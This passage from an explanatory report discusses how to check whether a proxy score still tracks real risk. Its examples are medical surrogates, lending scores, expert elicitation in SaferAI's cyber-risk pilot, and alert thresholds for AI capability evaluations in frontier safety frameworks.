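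A proxy can work overall and still fail in particular groups. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) simulated 30 experiments with data from a video service. The proxy and the long-term outcome moved in the same overall direction in 97% of the experiments, but within groups of users, the proxy moved against the overall outcome 68% of the time. The 68% figure is not strong evidence because the groups were small enough for noise to reverse many of the signs. Nor is the 97% figure, because the outcome improved in 29 of the 30 experiments, so a rule that approved every change would have been right equally often. Still, checking a proxy separately in each group takes little work when the data exist.

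All this work assumes the next experiment resembles the earlier ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this assumption strong and say their method may do badly where conditions change quickly. Zito and colleagues say analysts at their company refit the proxy every five or six months. They also recommend a holdback, a group of users who get none of the changes the company launched because of the proxy. Comparing this group with everyone else shows whether the launches improved the real outcome.

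AI evaluators have far fewer than 300 past cases in which they saw both the score and the harm. The nearest equivalent would be a series of uplift trials with different models, but a new kind of model might not resemble those tested.

### How far would the mapping have to shift?

If nobody can show that the mapping has stayed the same, analysts can still ask how large a change would overturn the conclusion. A bank can rely more on its score if only an implausibly large change would overturn the conclusion than if a small one would.

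Hsiao and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation for medical trials. An earlier trial recorded both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new trial recorded only the surrogate. Their method starts from the two curves in the earlier trial that give the average outcome at each surrogate value, one for treated patients and one for untreated patients. It adds random smooth deviations to both curves, applies the altered curves to the surrogate values from the new trial, and calculates the treatment's effect on the outcome. Repeating this 500 times gives a range of possible effects, which they summarise in three ways:

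- The **resilience probability** is the share of the possible effects that are harmful. Despite the name, a lower figure is better.
- The **resilience bound** is a low point in the range, such as the effect that 90% of the possibilities exceed.
- The **resilience set** contains all the assumptions about the size and shape of the deviations for which the bound stays above zero.

They applied the method to two HIV trials that compared three drugs with two. The surrogate was the change over 24 weeks in the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The earlier trial had 830 patients with both measurements, and the new one had 352 with only CD4 counts. The resilience probability was 1.4%, with a standard error about as large, and the effect exceeded 0.41 in 90% of the possibilities. So harm seemed unlikely, at least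 as measured by the amount of virus, which is itself a surrogate for illness and death.

The result depends on how far the curves may move. The possible effects follow a normal distribution with the kind of random curve used here, and the two figures imply a mean of about 0.98 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. If typical deviations were twice as large, the standard deviation would be 0.9 and the probability of harm would rise from 1.4% to about 14%. The shape of the deviations also matters, because rapid wiggles tend to cancel out across patients, while a deviation that lifts or lowers a whole curve does not. Hsiao and colleagues chose the size and shape themselves, because how much such curves usually differ between trials can't be estimated from a single earlier trial.

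The resilience set is therefore the most useful of the three measures, since it shows which assumptions lead to which conclusion. A simpler version works for an ordinary score. Suppose each point on a score has meant 0.1 percentage points of risk, a case scores 30, and the limit is 4%. The estimated risk is 3%, so the case stays within the limit unless the risk per point rises by more than a third. Lending records show that a margin of a third would not always have been enough, since the default rate at a VantageScore cut-off of 750 doubled between 2003 and the years 2006 to 2008. There is no comparable record for AI models to show how large a shift is normal.

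### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When there are no outcomes to fit a mapping from the proxy to the risk, experts can estimate the mapping. The Cybench pilot by Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, is a small example of how this works and where it goes wrong.

The pilot covered one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group already inside a large company's systems creates working malware. Murray and colleagues chose five of Cybench's 40 hacking exercises, which the fastest human teams had solved in 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. In a two-hour online workshop, experts in two groups spent about 15 minutes on each exercise. They read a description, wrote down an estimate, discussed the other estimates in their group, and gave a final estimate.

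Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues then excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The final estimates for a model that could solve the hardest exercise, from a baseline of 25%, were:

| Group | Final estimates | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70%, 70%, 75% | Many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that can solve such exercises would help them a great deal |
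| B | 38%, 38% | Real attacks involve many connected problems, and few criminals know how to use a model well |

The estimates hardly differ within each group, so they are closer to two opinions than to five. Their average, about 58%, is a figure that nobody in the workshop believed. Everyone made the same assumption about what models can do, but they disagreed about whether success in isolated exercises carries over to real attacks. More exercises of the same kind wouldn't settle that, so Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies instead.

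Some estimates fell as the exercises' solve times rose. One expert gave 45% for a model that could solve the 42-minute exercise and 40% for one that could solve the 123-minute exercise, explaining that the second was more tedious but needed less creativity. Solve time is therefore an imperfect measure of what matters to an attacker. Several participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates each time, because they saw the exercises in order of solve time. Others were unsure whether the model could solve an exercise reliably or just once, and how good the company's defences were.

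The models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, could consistently solve only exercises with solve times up to about half an hour. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable, as their complete attacks on AISI's simulated network showed. Evaluators now need the upper end of the mapping, where the two groups disagreed most.

SaferAI later extended the approach from one step to whole attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six stages:

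1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate all of these without AI, from past incidents where possible.
4. Choose an indicator for each quantity, usually a benchmark that models have not saturated.
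5. Ask experts how each quantity would change for models at about five levels of ability.
6. Draw values from the experts' ranges thousands of times and combine them into a distribution of yearly damage.

For example, suppose 20 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 10% chance of getting in, a 25% chance of producing working malware once in, and a 20% chance of then reaching its goal. That gives 200 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.2, or one successful attack a year. The pilot's estimates for the most capable model raise the chance of producing working malware to 38% or 75%, and successful attacks to 1.5 or 3 a year. If the model also doubled the number of attempts and raised the chance of getting in to 15%, the totals would triple, to 4.6 or 9. So a benchmark of malware skills could reflect less than half of the added risk even if its mapping were perfect.

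Writing the steps down shows which estimates matter most and where experts disagree. It also produces claims that later evidence could contradict. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and yearly losses barely change, something in the model is wrong. Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by secretly altering three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can spot an implausible baseline, though the test involved only one person and didn't cover his estimates of what AI would change.

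The calculation tends to understate risk. It includes only the routes to a successful attack that its authors thought of. It also assumes that the number of attackers doesn't depend on their chance of success. If doubling that chance also doubled the number of attackers, successful attacks would quadruple, but the calculation would show them only doubling. Because experts give a range for the average damage, the results probably understate rare disasters, which Murray and colleagues suggest modelling separately.

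The method is also slow, since one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts. When they gave it two benchmarks that measure similar skills, its estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The estimates were consistent but could still be wrong, and they closely matched those of only one of the pilot's two groups of experts.

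Murray and colleagues compare their approach with aviation, where US rules require catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming this from experience alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. Aircraft engineers can instead combine the failure rates of individual parts, many of which they can test thousands of times. An AI risk model also combines estimates for separate parts, but many of those estimates rest on judgement.

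### Monitoring while the outcomes come in

Some harms are rarely observed mainly because they take a long time to occur. A bank can assess a batch of loans long before they end by comparing its defaults with those of earlier batches at the same age. Suppose 1% of past loans defaulted within a year, and a fifth of those defaults came in the first six months. A new batch of 10,000 loans should then have about 20 defaults after six months, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 (√20) from chance alone. If it has 40, that is about 4.5 standard deviations more than expected, and the bank has good reason to act before the year ends.

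It still can't be sure that twice as many borrowers will default by the end of the year. The same borrowers may be defaulting earlier, for example because their first payments were larger. Projecting the total from the early figures assumes that the timing of defaults has not changed.

For very safe loans, the early count of defaults is too small to be much use. If only 0.1% of loans normally default in a year, the bank should expect two defaults in the first six months. An alarm set at six defaults would go off by chance less than 2% of the time, but it would also go off only about 21% of the time if the true rate had doubled. The bank could watch late payments instead, which are much more common, but it would then be relying on a proxy again.

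An evaluator can monitor attempts at misuse, near misses and reported incidents. These counts depend heavily on how much people search and what they can see. If a developer doubles the staff searching for misuse, the count may rise even though misuse has not. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers may never appear in anyone's records.

Monitoring also has blind spots that more staff can't remove. Solozobov's experiment with delayed fraud outcomes showed that incoming data can't reveal a change in risk when the cases look the same as before. Acting on a high score creates a second blind spot. If a developer responds by adding safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous, and the record is the same in both cases. A technology company can solve this with a holdback, a random group that doesn't receive the intervention,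 and a lender can approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. But nobody could responsibly release a possibly dangerous model without safeguards to find out whether they were necessary.

### Setting the alert below the danger level

Evaluators won't see outcomes in time to correct a mistake, so they have to act before the score reaches the level that seems dangerous. How far below that level they should act depends on how fast the score rises, how often they test and how precise the test is.

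Let D be the score at which the danger begins, v the growth in the score per year, τ the time between tests in years, and s the standard error of one measurement. The alarm has to go off at the last test before a model reaches D. At that test, the true score could be as low as D − vτ. The measured score could be lower still, through error. If errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of measurements are no more than 1.645s too low, so the alert level should be

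A = D − vτ − 1.645s.

With growth of 15 points a year, a test every four months and a standard error of 2 points, the margin is 15 × 4/12 + 1.645 × 2 = 5 + 3.3 = 8.3 points. If the danger began at 160, the alert level would be 151.7. Scores growing at this rate would pass the alert level about 6.6 months before reaching 160. Only a test can trigger the alarm, and the next one could be up to four months later, so if we ignore measurement error, the warning would come between 2.6 and 6.6 months ahead.

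| Situation | Margin in points |
|---|---|
| Test every four months | 8.3 |
| Test every month | 4.5 |
| Test every four months, and safeguards take two months to install | 10.8 |
| Test every four months, and better tools could add 4 points | 12.3 |
| Test every four months, and D has a standard error of 5 | 13.9 |

The third row includes response time in the interval, since an alarm is no use if the model becomes dangerous before anyone can act. The fourth allows for weak elicitation. In the last row, which is the most realistic, the evaluator is unsure what score is dangerous and so needs the largest margin. The two errors combine to √(2² + 5²) = 5.4 points, and 1.645 times that is 8.9. Testing every month would reduce the margin by less than four points, so the evaluator would gain more from finding out what score is dangerous.

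The formula also assumes steady growth. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. At 15 points a year, that is a jump of almost 9 points, more than the margin in the first row. An evaluator can allow for such jumps by using the largest one on record instead of the average growth, or by testing every new model regardless of the date.

AI companies use similar alert levels. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets "indicator" thresholds for automated tests. A model that reaches one may have a dangerous capability, so OpenAI investigates more closely, for example with outside experts or laboratory studies. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, uses "alert thresholds", which signal that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. In 2025 the company reported that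 Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one of its cybersecurity levels but not the level itself, and said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

Google DeepMind's definition is close to the formula above because it accounts for the time between tests. OpenAI's indicator threshold instead marks the point where the capability may already be present, so any allowance for growth depends on where OpenAI sets the threshold. Neither framework gives a formula for the margin.

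In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, a sixfold increase adds 0.168 × ln 6 = 0.30 to a model's capability score, and leading models were gaining about 0.55 a year. A sixfold increase therefore equals more than six months of progress, or about 8 points at a rate of 15 points a year. An evaluator who used only the compute rule would need a margin of about 11 points instead of 8.3.

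### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

The meaning of crossing a threshold depends on how the tested skill relates to the harm. If nobody could cause the harm without the skill, a model that clearly lacks it can't help much, so a low score rules out danger. A high score is weak evidence of danger, because the harm may require other things too, as Ho and Berg argued about biology tests. Other tests include everything the harm requires, as a complete attack on a realistic, well-defended network would. Passing such a test shows that the model is dangerous, but failing it is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker might succeed by an easier route or with better tools.

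Suppose 20% of new models are dangerous. On a screening test, 98% of dangerous models and 50% of safe ones score high. On a demonstration test, 50% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones score high.

| Result | Chance the model is dangerous after the screening test | Chance the model is dangerous after the demonstration test |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 33% | 86% |
| Low score | 1% | 11% |

It seems natural to run the easier screening test first and the demanding demonstration test only on models that score high. Suppose a model scores high on the screening test and low on the demonstration test. If the two results are independent among dangerous models and among safe ones, the high score multiplies the odds of danger by 0.98/0.5 and the low score multiplies them by 0.5/0.98. These cancel exactly, so the chance of danger returns to its initial 20%. A developer who treated the second result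 as clearing the model would be wrong, because the demonstration test cannot clear a model. Anthropic faced similar uncertainty when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards after inconclusive tests.

Whether 20% is enough to act on depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If F is the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss, acting is better when the chance of danger is above F/(F + M). This threshold is 20% if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and about 2% if it is 50 times as bad. With the 2% threshold, only a low score on the screening test in the example would justify doing nothing.

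With a threshold of 2%, up to 49 in 50 of the alarms that only just cross it will be false. People may stop responding after dozens of false alarms, so the first response should be something easy to carry out, such as a longer test. Stopping a release is much more disruptive, which raises F and therefore the chance of danger needed to justify stopping. This is a good reason to have two thresholds, a low one for investigating and a higher one for stopping.

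The same trade-off determines the margin for error in the alert level. A multiplier of 1.645 gives a 5% chance of missing a model that is about to become dangerous. Cutting this to 1% takes a multiplier of 2.33, which widens the margin from 8.3 to 9.7 points and triggers the alarm about a month earlier. If a miss could be catastrophic, the extra month of caution for each model seems justified.

### When to check the proxy again

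A validated proxy can later stop tracking the risk without any change in its score. Some events make this likely enough that the user should recheck the proxy immediately.

| Event | What may have changed | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores go beyond the range in the original data | The mapping there is a guess | Run a new trial or ask experts again |
| Most cases score near the maximum | Real differences no longer show | Add harder questions and retest old models |
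| The score starts to decide money or permission | People have a reason to change it | Compare results on public and hidden questions |
| Developers adopt a new training method | Models may reach the same score with different skills | Compare several tests of the same hazard |
| A law, a relief programme or a new defence takes effect | The same score may carry a different risk | Recalculate the harm expected at each score |
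| An incident involves a case with a low score | The test may miss a route to harm | Find out which skill or condition it left out |

A single incident at a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the proxy has failed. A bank that makes 10,000 loans with a true default rate of 0.1% should expect about ten defaults. But if evaluators put the chance of harm from a model at one in a million and the harm happens within months, they should suspect the estimate before bad luck. Suppose they were 99% sure of that figure and saw a 1% chance that the true risk was one in a hundred. After the incident, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of the higher risk.

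Other changes happen too gradually to count as events. Borrowers' habits shift, criminals learn to use models better, and test questions leak a few at a time. Rechecking the proxy on a set date catches these changes, and the date should be sooner where the relation between score and risk has changed quickly before. A bank can recheck using each year's defaults, while an AI evaluator may have to repeat an uplift trial or a round of expert estimates.
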